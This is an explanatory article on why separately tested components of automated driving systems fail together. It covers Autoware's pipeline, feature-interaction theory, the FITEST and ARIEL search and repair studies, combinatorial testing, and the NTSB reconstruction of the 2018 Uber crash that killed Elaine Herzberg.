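# Interaction failures in autonomous vehicles: why separately tested parts misbehave together, and how safety can be argued

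## How driving software is assembled from separately tested parts

An autonomous vehicle can drive without a human at the controls, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis such as Waymo's. The hardware and software that perform the whole driving task when engaged make up the automated driving system (ADS). Engineers build an ADS from components, such as an object detector or a brake controller, each with its own job and its own interface to the rest of the system. Different teams, and often different companies, develop these components and test them largely one at a time.

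Nobody could build such a machine without that division of labour. But it also allows a kind of accident in which every component does roughly what its builders intended and the vehicle still does something dangerous. Knowing what the components pass to one another helps explain how this happens.

### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead of a self-driving car. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes in detail how the software responds.

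Driving software starts with data from the sensors. Cameras produce images, radar produces a rough list of objects, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces a point cloud, a large set of points in three dimensions. Perhaps a few dozen of those points lie on a pedestrian, but nothing in the raw data marks them as a person.

The perception part of the ADS turns this data into a list of objects. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, several detectors can work side by side. Some are neural networks trained to find pedestrians, cars or bicycles, while a simpler routine groups neighbouring points into unlabelled clusters. Another routine merges the results. A tracker then gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity, and an interpolation step keeps an object on the list when a detector briefly misses it. Autoware's perception component also handles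 prediction, a separate job that estimates what other road users will do next. Prediction uses the map and the surroundings to produce possible future paths for the pedestrian, with a probability for each.

The result is a message with fixed fields. In the format described on Autoware's *Perception* page, the pedestrian's entry holds an identifier, a probability that the object exists, and class labels from a list of twelve, also with probabilities. It also holds position, velocity and acceleration, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, as well as a shape and the predicted paths. It has no field for whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone or waving the car on. Two cruder outputs accompany the list of objects. One is the set of points that belong to obstacles, without shape or speed. The other is a grid map that marks the areas hidden from the sensors, where somebody might step out.

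The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed. According to Autoware's *Planning* page, it receives all of the above, along with the map, the state of the traffic lights and the car's own position and motion. It outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. For the pedestrian, the speeds would fall to zero a few metres before the crossing point. The trajectory doesn't include the pedestrian, so the controller that receives it can distinguish an emergency stop from a gentle halt at a red light only by these numbers.

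That controller compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and computes a target steering angle and a target acceleration, here a strongly negative one. In Autoware's *Control component design*, the command then passes through a gate, which limits abnormal values and selects between this command and any sent by a remote operator or an emergency-stop function. An adapter looks up which brake-pedal position produces the requested deceleration on this model of car, and the car's own brake electronics then apply the brakes. Autoware's developers assume that those electronics include anti-lock brakes and stability control, and warn that control may be unreliable without them.

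The whole chain relies on assumptions like this one. Autoware's *velocity controller design*, a page for an older version of the software, describes a design that separates steering from speed and computes the steering as if the car tracked its target speed perfectly. That is nearly true on a dry road at a steady speed, but less true when the car brakes hard on wet leaves. An engineer who tests the steering controller with an ideal speed signal will never see the difference.

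Commercial systems now have fewer interfaces between parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large "foundation model" in which an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second encoder interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car, and a decoder predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the trajectory. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company dismissed the older style, with a separate model for every task, as "modular spaghetti". Competitors increasingly rely on a single "end-to-end" system, which in its purest form converts camera pixels directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised that trend in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Larger models still leave some interfaces in place. Waymo keeps an explicit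 list of objects between its learned parts so that other software can check it, a separate validation layer checks each trajectory, and the brakes are still a separate component.

### What each level of testing can show

The cheapest way to test a component is by itself, on a bench. Engineers run the pedestrian detector on labelled images and count the pedestrians it misses, or mount a brake unit on a rig and measure how fast the pressure builds. These tests reveal faults inside the part early, and engineers can repeat them after every software change. But the engineers also choose the inputs, so the detector isn't tested on images from a dirty, vibrating roof camera unless somebody thought to include them.

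Replay and simulation test much more of the chain. Replay feeds the software sensor data recorded on a real drive, so the surrounding traffic cannot react to what the software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded car behind carries on exactly as before. Closed-loop simulation replaces the recording with traffic that reacts. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative simulator, the World Model, in February. In one example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then continues the scene with artificial camera and lidar images. Developers can repeat rare events this way as often as they like. However, simulated pedestrians behave according to a model, and a failure that depends on something missing from that model will not appear.

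On a closed course, a private track with staged traffic, a real vehicle brakes for a dummy. The timing, heat and brake response are now real, but the tests still cover only scenarios that the staff planned.

The remaining evidence comes from driving on public roads. Companies usually start with a trained driver behind the wheel to protect the public, but if the driver takes over even a second early, testers can't see what the car would have done. Waymo argues that only driverless miles expose the situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". It has an interest in saying this because it has more driverless miles than almost any other company, but its reasoning seems sound. The drawback is that driverless testing makes passengers and passers-by part of the experiment.

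*Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles* (Sanghi, 2026) lists failures that the earlier levels of testing miss. Sensor clocks drift apart, so perception and control use data from different moments. Vibration and heat shift a camera from its calibrated position. In dense traffic, logging, networking and perception compete for processor time, and a module that met its deadlines on the bench starts to miss them. After a reset, the driving software may send commands before the vehicle is ready to accept them. Often the software keeps running and the car just brakes late. Replay misses many of these failures because it preserves a single order of events, and simulation misses many because its timing is usually more regular than a vehicle's. Sanghi, an engineer who has worked at the self-driving companies Argo AI and Cruise, gives no counts, so the article is better evidence that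 such failures happen than of how often.

### Broken parts, missing requirements and interactions

A test checks a system against a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to test or prove. "Report any pedestrian within 60 metres in under 200 milliseconds" is a specification, but "take care near pedestrians" is too vague to be one. Specifications are easier to write for single components than for the whole vehicle, because some of the vehicle's behaviour is emergent, meaning that it does not appear when any part is tested alone. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, counts safety among the properties that emerge from interactions. Whether a brake is safe, for example, depends on which car it is in and what is commanding it.

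Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complains that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents are caused by component failures. Accidents also happen when every component works as designed. The pedestrian example can illustrate the difference between these two kinds of accident.

If a corroded connector cuts off the lidar and the car hits the pedestrian, a part has broken, and a bench test would show that it no longer meets its specification. If everything works but nobody required the car to slow down beside parked vans that might hide a person, the requirements have a gap. An interaction failure can happen even when the detector and planner both meet their specifications and pass their tests. For example, the detector might report the pedestrian within 200 milliseconds, as specified, while the planner's specification was written on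 the assumption that object data would never be more than 50 milliseconds old. At 50 km/h, the car travels about two metres in the extra 150 milliseconds.

The line between a faulty requirement and an interaction failure is blurred. One could say that a requirement on the age of the data was missing, and Leveson attributes most software-related losses to requirements errors, including wrong assumptions about the system the software controls. A workable test is whether the part would behave acceptably with a different detector or planner. If it would, the failure is an interaction. If it would misbehave whatever it was paired with, the requirement is at fault.

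### The feature interaction problem

Telephone engineers faced these problems decades before car makers did. Once computers took over telephone switching in the 1960s, companies could sell optional extras, or features. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A feature interaction occurs when one function behaves differently because another is present or active.

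The classic example, described by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) in *Feature Interaction*, involves a telephone subscriber with two features. Call waiting announces a second incoming call while the first is still in progress, and call forwarding when busy sends that second call to another number. When a second call arrives, both features apply, and whether the exchange announces the call or forwards it, one of them fails to do its job. Engineers who test either feature alone will find nothing wrong with it, and Calder and colleagues remark that features are usually tested alone.

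Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, puts the condition into logic. Let F₁ and F₂ be two features and Φ₁ and Φ₂ their specifications. An interaction exists if

F₁ ⊨ Φ₁ and F₂ ⊨ Φ₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies", ⊕ for running the two together and ∧ for "and". In the telephone case, Φ₁ requires the exchange to announce every second call to the subscriber and Φ₂ requires it to send every second call elsewhere. No exchange can do both with the same call.

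Some interactions are deliberate. If engineers rank the telephone features that handle a busy line, the highest-ranking one acts and the others stay idle, contrary to their stand-alone descriptions. Zave regards this as entirely desirable. Atlee gives an example from cars, where an anti-theft system locks the doors and an accident-response system unlocks them after a crash. The developers foresaw the conflict and resolved it, so a thief cannot unlock a parked car by kicking it. Problems come from the combinations that nobody foresaw, and these multiply much faster than the features do. In principle, developers could specify in advance how every feature should behave alongside every other, but Atlee quotes Zave's reply that dividing a system into features was supposed to spare them exactly this work.

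Functions in a car often compete for the same machinery. *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain* (Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce, 2008) therefore defines conflicts by the requests that functions send to actuators, the devices that turn commands into forces, such as brakes, throttle and steering. Two functions conflict if one requests braking while the other requests none, or if their throttle requests differ by more than a threshold set by an expert, for example |throttle₁ − throttle₂| > 10. Requests made at different times can also conflict, because brakes and engines take time to respond. For example, a request for full throttle can clash with a request for very little a moment later. Functions can also conflict through different actuators, since brakes and throttle both change the car's speed.

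Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues thought cars were easier to analyse than telephone networks because manufacturers fixed the set of features at release, each car ran one copy of each feature, and there were only 10 to 20 actuators to consider. The first advantage has since weakened. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of retraining and redeployment, so the software on the road may differ from the version an analyst examined.

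### Three ways for parts to interact

Parts of a driving system can interact through a shared actuator or resource. The clearest example is conflicting brake requests. Autoware's command gate chooses between them using priorities set in advance, so its choices are only as good as those priorities. Parts also share processor time and memory. A burst of logging can delay perception even though the two are otherwise unrelated.

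Parts can also interact through data passed along the chain, as with the late pedestrian report and Sanghi's drifting clocks. This data can cause problems even when it is correct by its producer's standards. Autoware's interpolation step keeps briefly lost objects in its list because a flickering list is hard to use, but a planner that treated every entry as certain could brake for someone who is no longer there.

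The last way functions affect each other is through the car's motion. Each function changes the motion, the sensors measure the change, and other functions respond to it, with no message passing between them. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software Using Lightweight Analysis* (Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, and lane centring, which manages steering. Each works alone, but without coordination the two together could produce enough sideways acceleration to roll the car over. In a bend of radius r at speed v, sideways acceleration is v²/r, so going from 50 to 70 km/h nearly doubles it. The two functions use different actuators, so searching the software for a device that both control would find nothing.

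This route also includes other road users. When the car brakes for the pedestrian, the driver behind swerves, and the swerving car becomes a new object for perception to report. Zave describes a similar case in telephony, where Alice and Bob each switch on a feature that keeps trying to connect them as soon as both lines are free. Both copies dial at about the same time, find the other line busy, wait the same short time and dial again.

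## Driver-assistance features that fail only in combination

In theory, cruise control and lane centring can together cause a car to roll over, but that example doesn't show how often such failures survive in designs that engineers have already checked for conflicts. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for these failures in two designs from IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensing systems to car makers. IEE's engineers had written rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about, but an average run of the researchers' search still found about six failures in one design and seven in the other.

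### Four features and one set of brakes

Both designs, SafeDrive1 and SafeDrive2, contain the same four features. Cruise control adjusts speed and steering to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Traffic sign recognition brakes, accelerates or steers to obey signs. Pedestrian protection brakes for people, automated emergency braking brakes for other objects, and both accelerate the car back to its earlier speed once the danger has passed. All four features can therefore command both the brakes and the throttle.

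At every time step, each feature issues commands, and an integration component uses if-then rules to select which ones reach the actuators. For example, pedestrian protection takes over when a pedestrian is close and a collision is near. The two designs use different rules because the engineers had worked out two alternative sets of priorities.

The researchers tested five safety requirements and made one feature responsible for each. Pedestrian protection must prevent collisions with pedestrians, and emergency braking must prevent collisions with cars. Sign recognition must stop the car at stop signs and keep it within the speed limit. Cruise control must keep the safety distance. A scenario counted as an interaction failure if the whole system violated a requirement but the responsible feature, running alone in the same scenario, did not. This definition is close to Atlee's logical condition,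 in a form a computer can check.

### How the search worked

Each test was a short drive in PreScan, a simulator that models the car's physics. The scene contained the self-driving car, a car ahead of it, a pedestrian about to cross and one traffic sign. The test generator varied nine quantities, including the speeds of both cars, the pedestrian's direction and the density of the fog. Fog density had ten levels, and the other eight quantities varied continuously. One simulation took about two minutes (Ben Abdessalem, 2019, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*), so trying scenarios at random would have taken too long.

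Their program, FITEST, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a varied set of random scenarios, scores them, and recombines and mutates the best ones to make the next generation. The score guides the whole search. For every branch in the integration rules and every safety requirement, FITEST tries to push a number Ω from 3 down to 0:

- Ω = 2 + (distance from executing the branch), if the scenario has not executed it
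- Ω = 1 + (distance from an unsafe override), if the scenario has executed the branch but the component has not unsafely overridden the responsible feature
- Ω = (distance from violating the requirement), if both have happened

An override is unsafe if the actuator receives a riskier command than the responsible feature requested, such as 40% braking when pedestrian protection requested 80%. Each distance is scaled between 0 and 1, so a scenario that scores 0.2 has reached the right branch, overridden the right feature and come close to an accident. FITEST generates new scenarios from it. When a scenario reaches zero, FITEST stores it and stops searching for that target.

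The researchers compared this score with two simpler ones. They ran each version 20 times on each design for 12 hours per run, a total of 60 days of computing.

| What the test generator aimed for | Mean failures found, SafeDrive1 | Mean failures found, SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Executing every branch of the rules | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus violating requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus unsafe overrides (FITEST's full score) | 5.9 | 7.2 |

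Every run, including those in the top row, executed 100% of the branches. Branch coverage is a standard measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, but a team that stopped testing at 100% would usually have found nothing wrong with SafeDrive1.

The researchers then showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they had not known about them, and found ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that the failures were real, although the engineers reviewed only four and one of the researchers worked at IEE. The totals may also count one faulty rule more than once, because FITEST stores a separate failure for each branch and requirement.

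### One failure, second by second

The 2018 rules are confidential. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, published a simplified set for a system with the same four features, along with a failure that it produced. The component goes down this list and obeys the first rule that applies:

1. A pedestrian is close and a collision is near: use pedestrian protection.
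2. A collision with another object is near: use emergency braking.
3. The car is slower than the car ahead: use cruise control.
4. The car is over the speed limit and near the sign: use sign recognition.
5. There is a stop sign: use sign recognition.

The failure happens when the car follows a fast driver towards a 50 km/h sign. The rules and the outcome come from the paper, but the numbers in this example are only illustrative. The car is doing 60 km/h, the car ahead is doing 75 km/h, and the sign is 55 metres away. Cruise control accelerates the car at 1 m/s², and rule 4 applies within 40 metres of the sign.

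- **0 seconds.** There is no pedestrian or obstacle, so rules 1 and 2 do not apply. Rule 3 does, and the car accelerates.
- **1 second.** The car is doing 64 km/h and the sign is 38 metres away. Sign recognition is now requesting the brakes and rule 4 applies, but so does rule 3, which comes first. The component discards the brake request.
- **2 seconds.** The car is doing 67 km/h, with 20 metres to go. Nothing has changed in the rules, so it keeps accelerating.
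- **3 seconds.** The car reaches the sign at 71 km/h, 21 over the limit.

Sign recognition on its own would have passed this test easily. Braking from 60 to 50 km/h over 40 metres requires a deceleration of only about 1 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. Cruise control also did what its designers intended.

Ben Abdessalem describes a worse version of the same mistake, in which the cruise control rule comes before the pedestrian rule and the car accelerates into a person who is crossing. Putting the rules in the right order may not be enough. If the pedestrian rule applies only when a collision is an instant away, it applies too late, and cruise control controls the throttle until then.

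### Ways to settle conflicting commands

A fixed ranking is the simplest way to resolve a conflict between features, and it works well when one feature should always take priority. Engineers can safely rank braking for a pedestrian above accelerating to keep up with traffic. But Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also describe a light turning from orange to red. The car ahead speeds up to get through, so cruise control tries to accelerate while sign recognition tries to brake. Sign recognition should take priority only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather, the shape of the road and the distance to the car behind. The ranking then needs conditions, which add up quickly. The two systems in the 2020 paper each had 204 integration rules for just four features.

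Another approach is to pass on the most cautious command for each actuator, meaning the strongest braking and the weakest acceleration. FITEST's definition of an unsafe override uses the same idea of caution. This is reasonable in the scenes the researchers simulated, which had no car behind, but on a real road the strongest braking command can cause a rear-end collision.

Engineers can also remove the conflict by switching one function off, as Uber did with the car maker's emergency braking in its test cars. Similar conflicts can arise at the planning level, where the planner may have to rank the rules of driving, for example when the only way around an obstacle is across a solid line.

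### Repairing the rules automatically

The 2020 paper introduced ARIEL, a program that repairs integration rules. It needs the faulty rules and a set of tests, some of which fail. The first job is to work out which rule to blame. Conventional tools compare the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. That does not help much here, because the integration component runs at each of 1,200 time steps and almost every test executes many of the same lines. ARIEL concentrates on the rule in force at the moment of failure, and gives more weight to severe failures. The suspicion attached to a statement s is

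Susp(s) = (Σ w·c / Σ w) ÷ (p + f)

where the sums run over the failing tests, w is the severity of each failure, and c is 1 if s belonged to the rule in force when the test failed and 0 otherwise. The shares of passing and failing tests that ran s at any point are p and f.

ARIEL then alters a suspicious rule. It can change a threshold, reverse a comparison, swap a plus for a minus or move the rule up or down the list, but it never adds a rule. In the speed-limit case, ARIEL swapped rules 3 and 4 and increased the distance at which sign recognition takes over, so that the car had room to slow down.

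ARIEL reruns all the tests after every change. It keeps a partial repair unless another stored repair does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. It stops when a single set of rules passes every test, including those that passed at the start. Those tests protect the other requirements, because one of them ought to fail if the swap stopped cruise control from working where it should.

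All 20 runs on each system fixed every failing test. This took five hours on average for the first system, which had four failing tests, and eleven hours for the second, which had two. The best competing method, a random search that could make several changes at once, fixed everything in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. A conventional genetic algorithm never fixed everything, because it evaluates a whole population of repairs in each round and completed at most two rounds in 16 hours.

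The other requirements seem poorly protected, however, because each system had only five passing tests for its 204 rules. The developers designed the tests to execute every branch, but the 2018 experiment showed that many failures can remain even when tests do this. Running FITEST on the repaired rules would be a much stronger check.

The researchers also asked the company's engineers how they themselves would fix the failures. The engineers almost always proposed a new rule for the situation that had gone wrong, but agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain and each addition can introduce new faults. ARIEL can't fix failures caused by a missing rule.

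Some newer tools do add rules. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 key moments from the log of a collision, near miss or traffic offence, and GPT-4 writes a new rule for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. One such rule lowers the cruising speed to 30 km/h in a junction if the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres. A repair took less than 15 minutes and cost $0.08, and Sun and colleagues found no harm to performance in normal scenarios. But if new rules are this cheap, the engineers' worry about long lists becomes more serious, because somebody still has to check each rule against all the others.

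*ADReFT* (2025) describes a learned model that corrects a driving system's decisions as it drives. Its developers measured how far the corrections departed from the original decisions, a sensible check because the corrector is another function that can apply the brakes. They used perfect perception data from the simulator, so the tests could not show how the corrector interacts with perception errors.

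### How many combinations there are

A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations of features switched on and off. Four features make 6 pairs and 16 combinations, while fifty make 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ combinations. Simulating each of those 10¹⁵ combinations once, at two minutes per simulation, would take more than four billion years.

Even these numbers understate the problem. The tests of SafeDrive varied the speeds, distances and fog but kept all four features on, so every failure came from just one of the 16 on/off combinations.

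If a fault appears whenever two particular settings coincide, software testers can find it without trying every combination of settings. The tests only need to include every pair of settings, and each test covers many pairs at once. Three on/off features have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: one with everything off, and three that each turn on a different two features. For fifty features, nine well-chosen tests are enough. Testers call such a set a covering array.

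This only works if real faults depend on few factors, and good evidence suggests they usually do. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied. NIST, the US standards institute, later reported in *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures, across thousands of reports, involved six variables or fewer. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example of a failure that needed two conditions, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing only pairs is not always enough, as Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise tests could identify anywhere from 50 to 97 percent of faults.

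### Whether a few factors are enough in driving

The speed-limit failure suggests that the finding could hold for driving too, because it needs only three conditions: the car ahead is faster, the car itself is over the limit, and the sign is near. The difficulty is turning this into a manageable set of tests.

Driving does not meet either of the two conditions that Kuhn and colleagues attached to their argument. They argued that covering all combinations of a few factors is as good as exhaustive testing if the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

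Fog is the only discrete input among SafeDrive's nine. A tester could divide each of the others into ten values, but that would give a billion scenarios, which would take about 3,800 years to simulate. A pairwise set would need somewhat more than 100 scenarios and would finish in an afternoon, but these scenarios would test only the chosen values. If the car hits a pedestrian only when the pedestrian starts 3.2 to 3.4 metres from the kerb, tests at 3 and 4 metres will both pass.

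Conflicts that develop over a sequence of actions are harder to test for. The braking at one time step changes the speed and distance at the next, so the dangerous state is often one that the tester did not choose. A test can specify that the car starts at 60 km/h, but whether cruise control and sign recognition conflict 30 metres before the sign depends on everything the car has done since. Covering every pair of starting values therefore doesn't guarantee covering every pair of states that arise during the test.

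The fault data also come from rather different software. NIST's collection includes medical devices, a browser, a server and a NASA database. The system closest to driving is TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions, and researchers had planted the errors in that study. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did not compare FITEST with a pairwise set of tests, so nobody knows how many of the SafeDrive failures a pairwise set would have caught. I expect it would catch conflicts that persist over a wide range of speeds and miss those that occur only in a narrow range.

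A model checker explores the possible states of a design mathematically, instead of sampling them, and reports any that break a stated property. Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, used one to find conflicts between pairs of features, including between requests made at different times. The method can find a rare sequence that tests would miss, but it works on simplified models of the features. The Luxembourg group judged that models with continuous physics, like SafeDrive's, are generally too large and too different in kind for model checking.

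### Extensions since 2025

Recent combinatorial methods address the problem of continuous values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a two-step approach in which testers use a covering array to choose ranges of values, then randomly sample exact numbers within each range, often according to how common they are on real roads. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines two-way or three-way coverage with extra tests at the boundaries of each range. Boundary tests should help find badly chosen thresholds if the tester's boundaries are near those in the software.

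*WM-Cov* (2026) goes some way towards dealing with sequence, because it classifies what happened during a simulation as well as the conditions at the start. Its categories include the kind of interaction between road users, the behaviour of the car and the type of failure. The coverage score is

Cov = α Σ w_d·Cov_d + (1 − α)·Cov_pair

where Cov_d is the share of the possible values of category d that the tests have reached, w_d is the weight of that category and Cov_pair is the corresponding share for selected pairs of categories. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A set of tests that included cut-ins and emergency stops, but never a cut-in with high collision risk, would lose marks for the missing pair. A high score still depends on somebody having defined the right categories.

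In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) extend the search from features in one car to several automated cars. They point out that most simulations surround the tested car with scripted traffic. Two self-driving cars can collide because each reacts to the other, even when either would avoid a scripted car on the same path. Their program, EVITA, records an interaction when a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign probably explains the change. It then searches for scenarios with many different interactions and as few cars as possible.

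In simulated city traffic with Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, while an earlier tool, DoppelTest, found 30 collisions of 4 types. Most impacts were at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h. Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their highway results support this. However, in the Apollo tests, DoppelTest triggered slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA but found fewer kinds of collision.

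## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that a division of Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own ADS. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

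The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the brakes, tyres and steering had no relevant defects. The radar detected Herzberg when the car was still more than 100 metres away, but the ADS never braked hard for her.

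### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was driving north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg walked from the central median, on the car's left, towards the far kerb at a point with no crosswalk.

Uber's perception software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other" (unknown). A person walking beside a bicycle fits none of these neatly. The software then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. There was no goal for an object classed as "other", so the software treated it as standing still.

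| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
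| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For the first four seconds, every prediction placed Herzberg outside the car's lane, so the planner did not slow the car for her. The car slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software classified her as stationary, so the planner produced a path to the right of her, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible. The software then detected an emergency, with the car about 22 metres from her, and delayed braking for one second.

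An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the ADS began a plan to slow down gently. The operator had looked up about a second before the impact and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. As the table shows, a new label usually reset the prediction to "standing still". If the label lasted a little longer, the prediction became "along the left lane", because vehicles and bicycles normally travel along lanes. Herzberg was walking at about 1.5 metres per second, so two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving sideways.

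The NTSB gives no reason for this design choice. One possible reason is that a change of label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, such as a parked car and a cyclist coming out from behind it. Giving the cyclist the parked car's history would produce a badly wrong speed estimate. The rule does little harm if labels rarely change, as in a test with cleanly labelled objects.

Uber's developers had also given pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB doesn't report the reason for this either, but it was probably that most people walking beside a road between crossings stay there, and a car that predicted all of them would step out would hardly move. The software could still predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block, but only from their observed velocity. That required a stable classification as a pedestrian and an unbroken tracking history,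 and the software had neither for Herzberg.

According to the analysis in the NTSB's final report, the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not assign them a goal of crossing the street. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the stronger claim that the software could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. One sentence in the NTSB report can also be read that way.

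The missing goal was also a gap in the requirements. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but the software's design left it out. No detector could have filled that gap completely, whereas discarding the history was harmful mainly because this particular detector kept changing its output.

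Such causes are hard to separate using only a log. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the Tempe crash as an example. The log shows that the predicted path was wrong, but not whether the prediction component was faulty or had received bad data from perception. The planner may also have been unprepared for jaywalkers. The paper's tool tests such possibilities in simulation by replacing one component's output with the correct output and running the scenario again. If the collision no longer happens, the tool identifies that component as the cause. On real bugs from open-source driving software, it identified the right component every time.

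Wan and colleagues did not apply their method to the Tempe crash, and the result might have been ambiguous if they had. A detector that classified Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout would have given the prediction component a history of her movement, while a prediction component that kept its history would have handled the changing labels better. If either replacement would have prevented the crash, no single component was at fault.

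Prediction can also lose a road user's history without any change of label. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) altered lidar data so that the detectors used in Apollo and Autoware found more objects and therefore ran more slowly. The average delay grew by up to 11.5 milliseconds. Driving software drops any frame that misses its deadline, so the percentage of dropped frames rose by 9%. The predicted paths of other road users then changed significantly, because prediction works from their past positions.

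### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more than a set amount of braking. The limits were 7 m/s² on deceleration, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. A low jerk limit makes braking smooth but slow to build. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

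When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that this was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, which was a reasonable concern with immature software. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

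If the danger remained after the second was up, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, because Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The reason given for leaving emergency braking off under computer control was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018) coverage of the NTSB's preliminary findings.

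These two rules conflict. By definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second at almost full speed, avoiding a real obstacle would require even more. The ADS would therefore never brake hard for someone who stayed in the way. It could do so only if the danger had eased during that second, for instance because the pedestrian had moved on.

A rough calculation shows how much each restriction mattered. Suppose the car is doing 43 mph (19.2 m/s), with 22 metres to go. If it brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed at the point of impact is

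v = √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

With the jerk limit, the deceleration after t seconds is only 5t. The speed is then 19.2 − 2.5t² and the distance covered is 19.2t − 0.83t³. The car covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds and is still travelling at between 34 and 35 mph, compared with the recorded speed of 39 mph.

Both results are approximate because they assume that the car held a steady speed until the extra braking began, although it was already slowing for its turn. Accounting for this would lower the jerk-limited figure to about 29 mph and barely change the other.

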